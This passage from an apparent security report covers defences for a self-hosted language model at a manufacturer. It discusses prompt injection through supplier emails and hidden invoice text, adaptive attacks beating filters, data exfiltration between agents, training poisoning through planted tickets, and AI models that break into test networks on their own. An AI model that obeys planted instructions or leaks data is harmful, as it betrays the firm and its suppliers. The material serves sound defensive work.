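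Separate credentials limit what a thief can reach with one stolen key. The invoice assistant, the ticket agent and the test system should each have their own credentials, which should not work in any other system. Juma recommends separate keys for development, testing and production, regular replacement, and no master key that works in all three. A key that only one service uses is also much easier to replace, which matters after an attack like the one on LiteLLM.

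Spending alerts may come too late. If misuse costs $100,000 a day, $50,000 in charges will build up while an alert goes unread for 12 hours. A hard limit stops the charges, but it can also stop legitimate work, and an attacker could exhaust it on purpose. Giving each service its own limit at least prevents a stolen test key from shutting down the invoice assistant.

Rate limits work faster. If the manufacturer's 2,000 staff each ask ten questions in an eight-hour day, they send an average of about 42 requests a minute. A limit of 1,000 a minute would leave plenty of room for busy periods. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. The limit would have let through 2,000 of them, or about 1%. Agents can make many requests for a single task, so they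 need separate limits.

Chat logs should be kept only briefly because they collect secrets from every department in one place. In an incident reported in February 2026, an ordinary configuration mistake by the developer of the app Chat & Ask AI left a database open, exposing about 300 million messages from 25 million users. If the manufacturer deletes chat text after 30 days instead of a year, a thief who copies the logs gets about 8% as much text.

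The firm also needs logs to investigate attacks, so one retention period won't suit every system. The manufacturer may discover a false invoice only when the real supplier complains about a missing payment, perhaps two months later, so it could keep the invoice assistant's inputs and outputs for 90 days and ordinary chats for 30. It could keep a smaller record for a year, showing who used the model, which documents the model fetched and which tools it called, without the text of the conversations. Only the security team should be able to read that record, since even a list of documents can reveal a planned takeover or a disciplinary case.

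## Limiting what a deceived model can do

Even if a firm patches its server and protects every account, its model can still follow a malicious instruction in a supplier's email. The manufacturer should assume that some injections will succeed, and build its systems so that a deceived model has access to little data worth stealing and can take few actions. Many products sold against prompt injection are instead designed to keep the model from being deceived at all.

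### Filters, training and warnings

Defenders can add a warning to the prompt that outside text should not be trusted, and they can train the model to ignore planted instructions. They can also use a filter, usually a small separate model, to screen text before the main model reads it or to check the answer afterwards. All of these defences do well against lists of known attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users who want forbidden content. The attacks came from automated methods that kept refining the text and from a contest with more than 500 participants. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the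 12 defences.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks which text the model may trust, or repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters text with a separate model | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate model | 71% |
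| MELON | Reruns the agent with a dummy request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks were far less successful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated mail, bank accounts and travel bookings, the standard attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the two prompting defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

These rates overstate the danger from an outsider who can only email the manufacturer. The researchers had plenty of computing power and could see the filters' confidence scores, which showed how close each attempt had come. An outsider would not see those scores. But an attacker can practise on a copy of any filter that is free to download, and Model Armor, which is proprietary, did no better than the rest. Nasr and colleagues call filters "useful—but limited", since they are easy to install and stop some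 unsophisticated attacks.

In the 2026 public competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's resistance depended mostly on its family and training method. The competition didn't test add-on defences, so its results neither confirm nor refute those in the table.

False alarms limit what a firm can do with a filter. Suppose the manufacturer receives 5,000 outside messages a day and its filter wrongly flags 1% of them. The filter would then raise 50 false alarms a day, or 12,500 in a working year, compared with the 20 planted messages in the earlier example. Staff are unlikely to investigate 625 harmless emails for each real attack. It is better to let flagged messages reach the clerk without an AI summary, because the clerk then spends only a minute reading each false alarm.

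### Searching with the user's own permissions

In permission-checked retrieval, the application sends the user's identity along with the question, and the search covers only files the user is allowed to open. The check has to come before the search picks its passages. If the software fetches the five closest passages and then removes the forbidden ones, the user may be left with none.

The main difficulty is keeping permissions current. If the index copies them once a night, someone who leaves the personnel department in the morning can still see its files that afternoon. Checking each passage's permissions on the file server avoids this but slows down every answer. Saved answers need the same check, or the application may show a clerk a reply it prepared for the finance director.

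In joint guidance on agents announced by the NSA (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that sorts customer support tickets. The agent checks permissions at start-up and relies on the saved result. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, uses account functions that should have required a new check, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend verifying identity and permissions at every request.

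An assistant that starts work when mail arrives has no user whose permissions it could use. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it may take there, and advises security teams to verify on whose behalf the agent acts. The invoice assistant acts for no particular user, so its account should be able to open only the message it is processing.

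Permission checks don't stop an injection, because a model that follows planted text still acts with the access of whoever asked the question. This makes a session with the finance director worth much more to an attacker than one with a trainee.

### Closing the ways out

Outbound network control limits which outside addresses a system may contact. A model server can usually start with no allowed addresses. The firm then adds the few it needs and enforces the list at the firewall, or at a proxy that all outgoing traffic must pass through. An agent's own settings are a poor substitute. For example, Atlassian's Rovo could still open web pages after the customer had switched off web search. The rules should also cover domain name lookups, because an attacker can hide data in the domain name.

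Data can also leave through an employee's browser, as in EchoLeak, so the chat page should load no images from outside and show links as plain text. The page can also list the sites it may load content from, and the browser then blocks content from all others.

Some agents have to open web pages. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests that a travel assistant should open only addresses that trusted sources returned, never ones it built itself. This is a good rule for internal agents too, because the usual way to steal data through an agent's web access is to have the model write the data into an address.

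Staff will complain about having to copy links by hand, and developers will complain about waiting for each new address to be approved. Data can still leak through addresses on the list. If the firm allows a popular code-sharing site, an attacker can open an account there and collect the data. Permitted domains can also expire, as in ForcedLeak, so somebody has to review the list.

Email is harder to control because sending it may be the assistant's job. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn that a deceived assistant can use invisible characters to hide data in a reply. A program can strip those characters before sending, but it can't reliably recognise a secret written in ordinary words.

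### Tools with narrow rights

A narrow tool gives a deceived model fewer choices. The manufacturer's ticket agent can use a tool that replies only to the current ticket instead of a general tool for sending mail. The model writes the text, and ordinary code fills in the customer's address from the ticket record, so a planted sentence can't redirect the reply. Similarly, a tool that looks up the status of one order is safer than one that runs any database query.

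Code outside the model should check each tool call before it runs. It can check that the agent is allowed to use the tool, that the order belongs to the customer, and that a refund is below the limit. A rule in the system prompt doesn't give the same protection, because an injection can make the model ignore it.

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (June 2026) tests two sets of such checks on 24 AgentDojo tasks. Both sets blocked every attacker call that a model attempted, but there were only 7 such calls under one set and 3 under the other. A GPT model attempted none, although the planted text reached it in 141 of 144 sessions. Its success on ordinary tasks fell by 13 percentage points under one set of checks and 8 under the other, but with so few tasks either drop could be chance. The better argument for these checks is that they work the same way however thoroughly an attacker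 has deceived the model.

A firm can test whether the code around a model would stop a malicious tool call by inserting the call directly, as if an attacker already controlled the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses this method. It takes much less work than inventing injections, and the result still holds when the firm changes its model.

The checks enforce only the rules somebody wrote down. If the ticket agent may refund up to $50, a deceived agent can refund $50 to everyone who asks, unless there is also a daily limit. The rules take time to write for every tool and need revising when the business changes.

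### Asking a person

The software can hold any action that is rare and hard to undo until a person approves it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would require this for system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. They add that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an injection could cause the agent to skip approval.

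Frequent approval requests don't work, because people stop reading them. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious. The approver will see a malicious request about once in 100 working days and should approve all the others. Checking each request properly, at two minutes apiece, would take more than three hours a day. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat tired or overloaded approvers as a safety risk.

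That is a reason to read the advice on network connections narrowly. A person should approve a new address once, when it goes on the list, rather than approving every connection to it.

The approver also has to see what will happen. If the model writes the approval prompt, it can be deceived into describing a transfer of customer records as a routine backup. Code should instead fill in the prompt with the tool, recipient and data from the call itself. Some actions are still hard to judge. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that ordinary users can't assess a list of system commands, and that checking an email is much harder through a voice interface than on a screen.

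Software can also ask for approval less often by requesting it only for calls that fail an automatic check. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent called PRUDENTIA that works this way and also plans its actions to avoid such calls. It needed fewer approvals without completing fewer tasks.

### Separating the dangerous powers

An agent becomes far more dangerous when it has certain powers at once, as in Willison's "lethal trifecta". Meta turned that idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

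- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

Willison's list is about data theft. Meta's last property is broader, so its rule also covers an agent that deletes records without sending anything out. If a task needs all three properties, Meta says a person or another reliable check must supervise the agent.

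Meta illustrates the choice with three versions of an email assistant. The first can read mail only from trusted senders, which keeps out most injections. The second works in a test environment without private data. The third can read everything but can write only to trusted recipients, unless a person has checked the draft. The first won't work for an accounts department that has to read strangers' invoices, and the second can do almost no real work, so most internal assistants will need to be the third kind.

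An agent's permissions can also change during a session. It might search the web first, then permanently lose all outside communication before it opens internal files. The order matters because text from the web stays in the model's input and can influence everything that follows. Starting a new session helps only if the agent carries over no memory from the old one.

Firms are most likely to break the rule by misjudging what counts as untrusted. The wiki, for example, contains untrusted text once someone saves a supplier's file to it. A system can also gain the power it lacked months later, when a colleague adds a connector. The threat model should list which of the three each agent has, and whoever adds a tool should update the list. Even an agent that follows the rule can mislead its user, as Meta acknowledges, and a user may approve a bad action without checking it.

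### CaMeL: plan first, then label the data

The Rule of Two restricts a whole session, whereas CaMeL (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) restricts individual pieces of data, so an agent can read hostile mail and still act. CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use one model to plan and another to read. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism clearly.

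Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to send the delivery date from a supplier's latest email to the warehouse.

1. The planning model reads only the clerk's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the date and sends it to the warehouse.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it as a variable, without showing it to the planning model.
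3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date.
4. The software labels the date with its source and with the people who may read it. Anything the program derives from the date inherits those labels.
5. Before the software sends the message, a policy written in code checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

An injection in the email can deceive the second model, but that model can only return a value. The attacker can make the warehouse expect the delivery on the wrong day, but can't add a step that searches the mailbox, because the plan was complete before the second model read the email. If the recipient's address had come from the email, the labels would let the policy block the message.

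The example also shows why CaMeL blocks legitimate work. The warehouse didn't receive the supplier's email, so a strict policy would treat the date as private and refuse a sensible request. The firm has to write an exception for colleagues and decide which ones it covers.

### How well CaMeL works

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a figure of 67% for the share of AgentDojo tasks the original system completed. Later tests found rates both well above and well below that. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues divided the benchmark's tools among several cooperating agents and ran CaMeL without data policies, so only the fixed plan protected the system. The table gives results for four of their five models. "Multi-CaMeL" is their extension of CaMeL.

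| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL | Attack success rate without CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |

Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even without an attack. Its completion rates leave those tasks out, so they are less certain than the other models' rates. The models that attackers hijacked most often also lost the most ability under CaMeL. Stronger models write better plans, but they may need the protection less. None of the five models has open weights, so a self-hosting firm would have to measure the loss of ability on its own model.

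Most of CaMeL's failures came from committing to a plan too early. If an email refers to an attached schedule, an ordinary agent opens the attachment, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allowed for that case.

Data policies cause a larger drop in task completion. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 banking tasks with its policies on, about half as many as the agent developed in that paper. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while that paper's own system completed 59. Both comparisons come from developers of rival systems, who had little reason to tune CaMeL carefully. But Nikolaou and colleagues, who were building on CaMeL, also found that it completed only 49 of 97 tasks when they ran it with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5.

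The security results are much more consistent. None of the 629 attacks in *SecureClaw* succeeded against CaMeL, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. These were a benchmark's standard attacks, against which warning prompts also seemed effective until someone adapted the attacks. CaMeL's protection comes from its design, since the program is written before any email is read and no wording in an email can change it.

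The remaining 0.2% came from agents passing text to each other. In one demonstration with three agents, all running CaMeL, one agent fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent put the resulting text into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the details to an outsider. Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and outside data through separate channels, and no attack in the test succeeded against it. The manufacturer's ticket and code agents would need the same separation.

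Other researchers have tried to reduce how many ordinary tasks an agent fails to complete because of such restrictions. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under a strict policy that blocked consequential actions once it had read untrusted content. A policy that tracked where each value came from raised this to 62.5%, compared with 83.7% for the benchmark's built-in defence alone. CaMeLoT checks the plan before any of it runs and sends a faulty plan back for repair. It can also enforce the order of steps, such as requiring approval before an agent disconnects a computer. It could express 22 of 28 CaMeL policies as checks made before the plan runs, but the other six depend on facts that emerge only during the run.

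Peters-Gill and colleagues note that CaMeL's software can miss indirect influence, where an untrusted value decides which branch of the program runs but the result keeps a trusted label. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL's use of two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that somebody has to maintain a policy for every tool. On a firm's own server, the extra calls compete with other users' calls for the same GPUs.

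### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

CaMeL is meant for an assistant that takes almost any request. Most internal systems do a few known jobs, and a firm can protect those with simpler defenses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What can still go wrong |
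|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | It can't handle a request outside the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside text | An attacker can change the content of a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can get itself misclassified |
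| Dual LLM | One model uses tools without seeing outside text, and another reads the text without tools | The reading model can return false or tampered text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Outside text can still change the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Hostile text in the fetched data remains |

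Their example for map-reduce is an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. In a careless design, instructions in one malicious file could make the agent collect other files and send them to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. The attacker can then at most get the malicious file classified as an invoice, which sending a fake invoice would also achieve.

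The patterns gain security by giving up flexibility. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models. A firm should therefore list the jobs it needs done before choosing a pattern. For an email assistant, they expect little loss from fixing the plan in advance, since a message from a stranger should rarely decide what the assistant does next.

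### What a self-hosting firm gains and loses

A firm that runs its own system controls every layer around the model. It can block the server's network access, rewrite the chat page and put its own checks between the model and the tools. A customer of a hosted assistant can correct file permissions and choose which connectors to switch on, but is otherwise limited to the provider's settings. A self-hosted model also stays the same until the firm replaces it, so earlier test results still apply.

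The manufacturer loses the provider's continuous work on new attacks. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes this work at Google. Staff and automated systems attack the products, and outside researchers earn rewards for reporting flaws. Google records the results in a central catalogue, then generates variants of each attack to retrain its filters and the Gemini model. For an urgent threat, it can change a central rule about links or tool calls without waiting for the retraining. Gavish gives no success rates, so the value of this work to a customer is unclear, but the manufacturer's small IT department can't reproduce it.

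Someone at the firm can spend half a day a month collecting newly published attacks, adapting a few to the firm's own mail and tickets, and running them against the current system. The firm can also install a free filter, but attackers can install the same one to test their attacks.

The manufacturer will probably have a model that is easier to deceive than the best hosted ones, but better ways to limit the consequences. These protect it only if somebody sets them up. An open-weight model connected to mail and files with default settings would probably be easier to deceive than the best hosted models and no better contained.

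### Redesigning the mail and invoice assistant

Suppose that over the past year, at the staff's request, the manufacturer's mail assistant has gained the ability to search the whole mailbox for background, open links to suppliers' portals and send replies. It now breaks the Rule of Two because it reads strangers' text, sees private data and communicates with outside parties.

In the new design, a reading model with no tools, memory or network access receives one message at a time. For an invoice, it fills in a form with the order number, invoice number, amount, currency, due date and bank account. Code rejects any value of the wrong type, such as a sentence in the amount field. For other mail, the model writes a short plain-text summary, which the clerk sees beside the original message and the sender's address. The software never passes that summary to another model.

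Ordinary code does the rest. It uses the order number to find the supplier in the purchasing system, then compares the amount with the order and the account with the supplier record. If anything differs or is missing, the invoice goes to a clerk, along with the supplier's phone number from the record. The payment system always uses the account in the supplier record, so the account on the invoice can only raise a warning.

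The invoice fraud email that Barracuda described contains hidden instructions meant to make the assistant tell the clerk to change the supplier's payment details. The form has no field for such advice. If the model reports the false account, the code flags it. If the hidden text makes the model report the genuine account, no warning appears, but the money goes to the genuine supplier. To redirect the payment, the attacker still has to get the supplier record changed, which requires the phone call, the second approver and the delay.

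The attacker can still get an invoice sorted as ordinary mail, so that the firm pays late, or plant a misleading sentence in a summary. The assistant therefore can't delete messages, move them out of the inbox or mark them as read.

The redesign takes away several things that staff liked:

| Task | What happens now |
|---|---|
| Explaining an invoice from earlier mail | The clerk opens a separate search assistant, which uses the clerk's permissions and can't send anything |
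| Fetching an invoice from a link | The clerk logs in to the supplier's portal |
| Replying to a supplier | Code sends a standard acknowledgement to the stored address, and the clerk writes anything else |
| Interpreting an unusual invoice, such as one that covers three orders | The clerk handles it |
| Correcting a supplier's details | Only a person can do this, under the payment rules |

If the manufacturer receives 300 invoices a day, 10% of them don't fit the form, and each exception takes three minutes, the redesign adds a noticeable 90 minutes a day to the clerks' work. The manufacturer could reduce that work by adding the most common exceptions to the form, but it shouldn't give the reading model a search tool to save time.

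The design fits most of the joint guidance. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend minimal permissions, explicit limits on what an agent can plan, separate agents for separate functions, and a default of stopping and asking a person when the situation is unclear. They would also want logs that the assistant can't write to or alter, and a phased introduction, which the manufacturer could start with 20 regular suppliers. Their guidance is less help in deciding what to do first, because it doesn't rank its more than 100 recommendations.

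Before the new assistant goes live, the manufacturer should test it without the model. A tester can fill in the form as an attacker would, with a false account, an inflated amount or a real order number from another supplier, and follow each entry through to the payment run. If any entry leads to a payment that no person has checked, the fault is in the code, and a model that is harder to deceive wouldn't fix it.

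## Ranking the attacks by cost and payoff and deciding what to defend first

The redesigned invoice assistant takes about 90 minutes of the manufacturer's clerks' time each day, in addition to the work of building it. Before committing to it, the firm should ask whether an outsider would bother to attack the assistant, and whether the same effort would prevent more theft elsewhere. The profit formula for payment fraud gives a rough answer, since it works for any attack, given guesses for the cost, chance of success and payoff.

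### Six attacks on the manufacturer

The comparison covers the manufacturer's three systems as they were at the start, all running the same model weights, and leaves out fixed costs. Each dollar spent on an attack returns pmV/c, so the attacker breaks even when the chance of success, p, equals c/(mV) and loses money below that.

Four of the attacks end in a false payment, and in each of them one believed request in ten gets past the firm's payment checks:

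- **Payment fraud.** Half the messages reach the right person, and one reader in five believes them.
- **Injection through mail.** The model follows the planted text 13% of the time, which is one reading of PromptArmor's result for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A clerk believes one doctored summary in five.
- **Retrieval poisoning.** An intruder buys a login and alters a supplier's wiki page, which stays up for five payments.
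- **Slow training poisoning.** An outsider files 50 planted tickets, with an 11% chance of a working backdoor. A clerk again believes one false summary in five.

The other two attacks bring in money differently. In stolen computing, a thief finds an open model server at one firm in 200 and resells a month of its use. In theft through a staff account, an intruder buys a login, has the chat assistant search the files, and finds something worth a ransom demand one time in ten. The share of victims who pay (28%) and the amount they pay ($60,000) are Chainalysis's figures for ransomware, and may be too high for theft without encryption.

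In the table, S marks a value from a source, P one that is partly sourced, and A an assumption.

| Attack | Cost per target | Chance of success | Share kept | Sum gained | Break-even chance | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen computing | $1 (A) | 0.5% (A) | 50% (S) | $14,400 (A) | 0.014% | $36.00 |
| Theft through a staff account | $1,000 (P) | 2.8% (P) | 80% (A) | $60,000 (S) | 2.1% | $1.34 |
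| Payment fraud | $200 (A) | 1% (A) | 50% (A) | $50,000 (S) | 0.8% | $1.25 |
| Retrieval poisoning | $870 (P) | 2.25% (A) | 50% (A) | $50,000 (S) | 3.5% | $0.65 |
| Injection through mail | $300 (A) | 0.26% (P) | 50% (A) | $50,000 (S) | 1.2% | $0.22 |
| Slow training poisoning | $2,000 (A) | 0.22% (A) | 50% (A) | $50,000 (S) | 8% | $0.03 |

Only six of the 24 inputs come entirely from a source, and four of those six are the same figure, Verizon's median loss of $50,000. Nobody seems to have published a success rate or a cost per attempt for any of these crimes.

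On these guesses, the three attacks that deceive the model lose money and the other three make money. Stolen computing has by far the best return per dollar, but only because scanning is nearly free. The thief also has to run a shop and find customers, and the expected profit is just $35 per firm scanned, compared with $50 for payment fraud and $344 for a staff account.

The staff account's narrow lead over payment fraud isn't meaningful. IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, recorded $435 million in reported losses from data breaches in 2025, about a seventh of the figure for business email compromise. That comparison isn't decisive either, because firms find it harder to put a figure on stolen data than on a missing payment.

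### Changing each guess tenfold

Because the return is pmV/c, a tenfold error in any one of these values changes the return tenfold, although a share or a chance can't rise above 100%. One such error can therefore swap the ranking of two attacks only if their returns are within a factor of ten of each other.

Stolen computing returns 27 times as much as the next attack, so it stays first. Slow training poisoning returns at most a twentieth as much as payment fraud, retrieval poisoning or a stolen account, so it stays behind those three, and it would still lose money if its return were ten times higher. The highest return among the other four attacks is just over six times the lowest, so one wrong guess could put any of them ahead of any other.

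But errors in estimates that two attacks share cancel out when the attacks are compared. Payment fraud and injection through mail have the same V, the same m and the same payment checks, so if the typical theft is really $5,000, both returns fall together. They differ only in cost and in the chance that somebody believes the message. If the model obeyed every planted instruction instead of 13% of them, injection would return $1.67 per dollar, not much more than ordinary payment fraud, because the clerk and the payment checks could still stop the theft. A phone call to the supplier protects the firm's money much better than making the model more resistant to injection.

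### Does attacking the model pay?

A sceptic would say that the table overstates the return on injection. It assumes that the firm has an assistant reading its mail, which an outsider can't confirm. If only one firm in five has such an assistant, the return falls from 22 cents to about 4. Payment fraud requires no knowledge of the model, works on firms that don't have one, and pays within days, while 50 tickets at two a week take half a year. Fraudsters also have an established way to get cash from a successful attack, whereas someone who extracts the manufacturer's customer list from a chatbot still has to find a buyer.

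Security staff sometimes worry about the wrong attack. *AI risk and resilience* (March 2026), a report by Google's incident response unit Mandiant, describes a client whose leaders told the security team to prevent model theft and training poisoning. The client's application called an outside company's model, so there was no model to steal and no training data to poison. Mandiant also found developers storing chatbot conversations in the browser's history, where anyone with access to the computer could read or alter them. The manufacturer hosts and fine-tunes its own model, so it can't dismiss theft and poisoning as quickly, but it could also prioritize the wrong attacks.

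A fraudster can combine injection with payment fraud, though the sceptic treats them as rivals. Barracuda's example was an ordinary false invoice with hidden text for the mail assistant. If the hidden text adds $10 to the cost of a message, it pays for itself when one extra target in 2,500 sends $50,000. A fraudster who spends $1,000 on a good text and puts it in 10,000 messages pays 10 cents for each, and needs one extra victim in 250,000 to break even. At that price, it hardly matters that most recipients have no assistant. The drawback of heavy reuse is that the first firm to report the text gives every filter maker a copy.

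Criminals have already used prompt injection to help an intrusion that had its own way of making money. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* that Mandiant responded in March to supply-chain attacks linked to TeamPCP, the group blamed for the backdoored LiteLLM packages. The group stole credentials for AI services, and its techniques included prompt injection against coding assistants and security scanners that use language models.

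An attacker also doesn't need a bank account if the model can reach something else worth selling. The manufacturer's ticket agent can read source code, which may contain working passwords. SANS reports an average asking price of $671 for access to a network, so an injection that costs $100 breaks even if it yields a saleable login 15% of the time. The model is assumed to follow planted text 13% of the time, which is close to break-even, but that figure doesn't account for the chance that the agent finds no password. The ticket agent is therefore a more plausible target than the invoice assistant, and the table understates the overall risk from injection because it only covers mail.

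This dispute doesn't apply to spies or competitors, because spies are paid a salary and a company that wants an assistant to recommend its product has no stolen money to launder.

### Google's argument and the price of labour

In the April 2026 post that reported its scan of the public web, Google gives an economic argument for why injection could become more common. It says attackers generally weigh cost against benefit. Injection used to be exotic and difficult, and a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. Google believes this could change soon, because more capable systems are more valuable targets and attackers have begun to automate their work with agents. In the formula, V and p would rise and c would fall.

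These changes would make injection more profitable than it is now, but not necessarily more profitable than payment fraud, because automation makes fraud cheaper too. The next table repeats the comparison with all labour 40 times cheaper, in line with the earlier assumption that the cost of researching a target falls from $200 to $5. The price of a stolen login stays at $671, and the cost of scanning for servers stays at $1 because scanning is already automatic.

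| Attack | Return per dollar now | With labour 40 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | $1.25 | $50.00 |
| Stolen computing | $36.00 | $36.00 |
| Injection through mail | $0.22 | $8.67 |
| Theft through a staff account | $1.34 | $1.98 |
| Slow training poisoning | $0.03 | $1.10 |
| Retrieval poisoning | $0.65 | $0.83 |

Injection becomes profitable, so Google may well be right that more people will try it. Payment fraud still returns almost six times as much. Retrieval poisoning gains little from automation because most of its cost is the stolen login. Even training poisoning covers its costs if a model can invent customers and write their tickets, though automation doesn't shorten the wait for the next quarterly fine-tune.

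If all these attacks become profitable, the limit is the supply of bank accounts to receive the money, which payment fraud, injection through mail and poisoned supplier pages all need. A gang with 20 such accounts will fill them the easiest way it knows, which is probably by emailing a clerk. Injection seems more likely to grow where the proceeds don't pass through a bank, such as stolen passwords, resold computing or small cryptocurrency payments by agents.

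So far, criminals seem to use AI mainly for fraud. The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 about scams involving AI, with losses of almost $893 million, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). The complaints cover every kind of scam, including many against private individuals.

### What $168 buys an intruder

AI can also break into networks itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks to measure this ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest network in every completed run without human help, even though AISI had not planted a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

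*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra needed $429 and 42.6 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test network.

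The manufacturer can't put $168 into the formula as the price of breaking into its own network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives three reasons: the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI also describes its ranges as starting where the attacker already has a foothold, so the $168 covers only the skilled work after entry. An intruder would still have to get in or buy a login.

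That is still a large saving. The staff-account row allows $671 for the login and $329 for labour. The labour budget pays for a day of searching files, but hardly for a person to take over a whole network. At AISI's price, the login and the takeover together cost $839. If defenders stop nine attempts in ten, and 28% of the remaining victims pay $60,000, of which the attacker keeps 80%, each attempt brings in $1,344 on average. That is more than the $839 cost, so a ransomware gang would still make money.

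Criminals can't order the version without safeguards, but they can use open-weight models, whose safeguards are easy to bypass. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. If that lag held, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps.

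An attacker's capability also depends on the software around the model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Booz Allen, a consultancy, tested the models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished, until cheap added software closed the gap. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for misuse in hacking and found that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. A firm that waits for news of one dangerous open-weight model may notice too late that attackers have become more capable.

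On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combine automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. The tools are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that later versions may be quieter.

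When intrusion gets cheaper, attackers who can get in another way have less reason to manipulate the model. Someone who controls the network can copy the file share directly instead of getting an assistant to summarise it. Retrieval poisoning is a partial exception because it needs a stolen login, so cheaper intrusion makes it cheaper too, but the same intruder could demand a ransom instead.

Other parts of the AI system become more attractive to attackers. The NCSC mentions illegal resellers, which implies that automated attackers also buy stolen computing, so more automated hacking increases demand for open model servers. Sophos (2026) reports that criminals now also harvest credentials connected to companies' AI services, and cites an incident in which attackers used stolen chatbot tokens to access customers' Salesforce accounts.

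The balance could shift back toward injection if firms patch quickly and close their servers. Those steps make intrusion more expensive, but firms still have to read their mail. Injection would then be one of the few ways in that hadn't become harder, which is a reason to limit the mail assistant's access now rather than wait for the first incident.

### Why a count of cases isn't a frequency

Intrinsec's atlas gives a different impression from the table. It concludes that tool abuse and supply-chain attacks are the most important current risks, because those two categories have the most public cases. Each has six of the atlas's 36 cases, a third in total.

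| Scenario in the atlas | Research cases | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 2 | 4 |
| Tool and agent abuse | 3 | 3 |
| Stolen computing and overuse | 0 | 3 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 3 | 2 |
| Retrieval poisoning | 2 | 0 |

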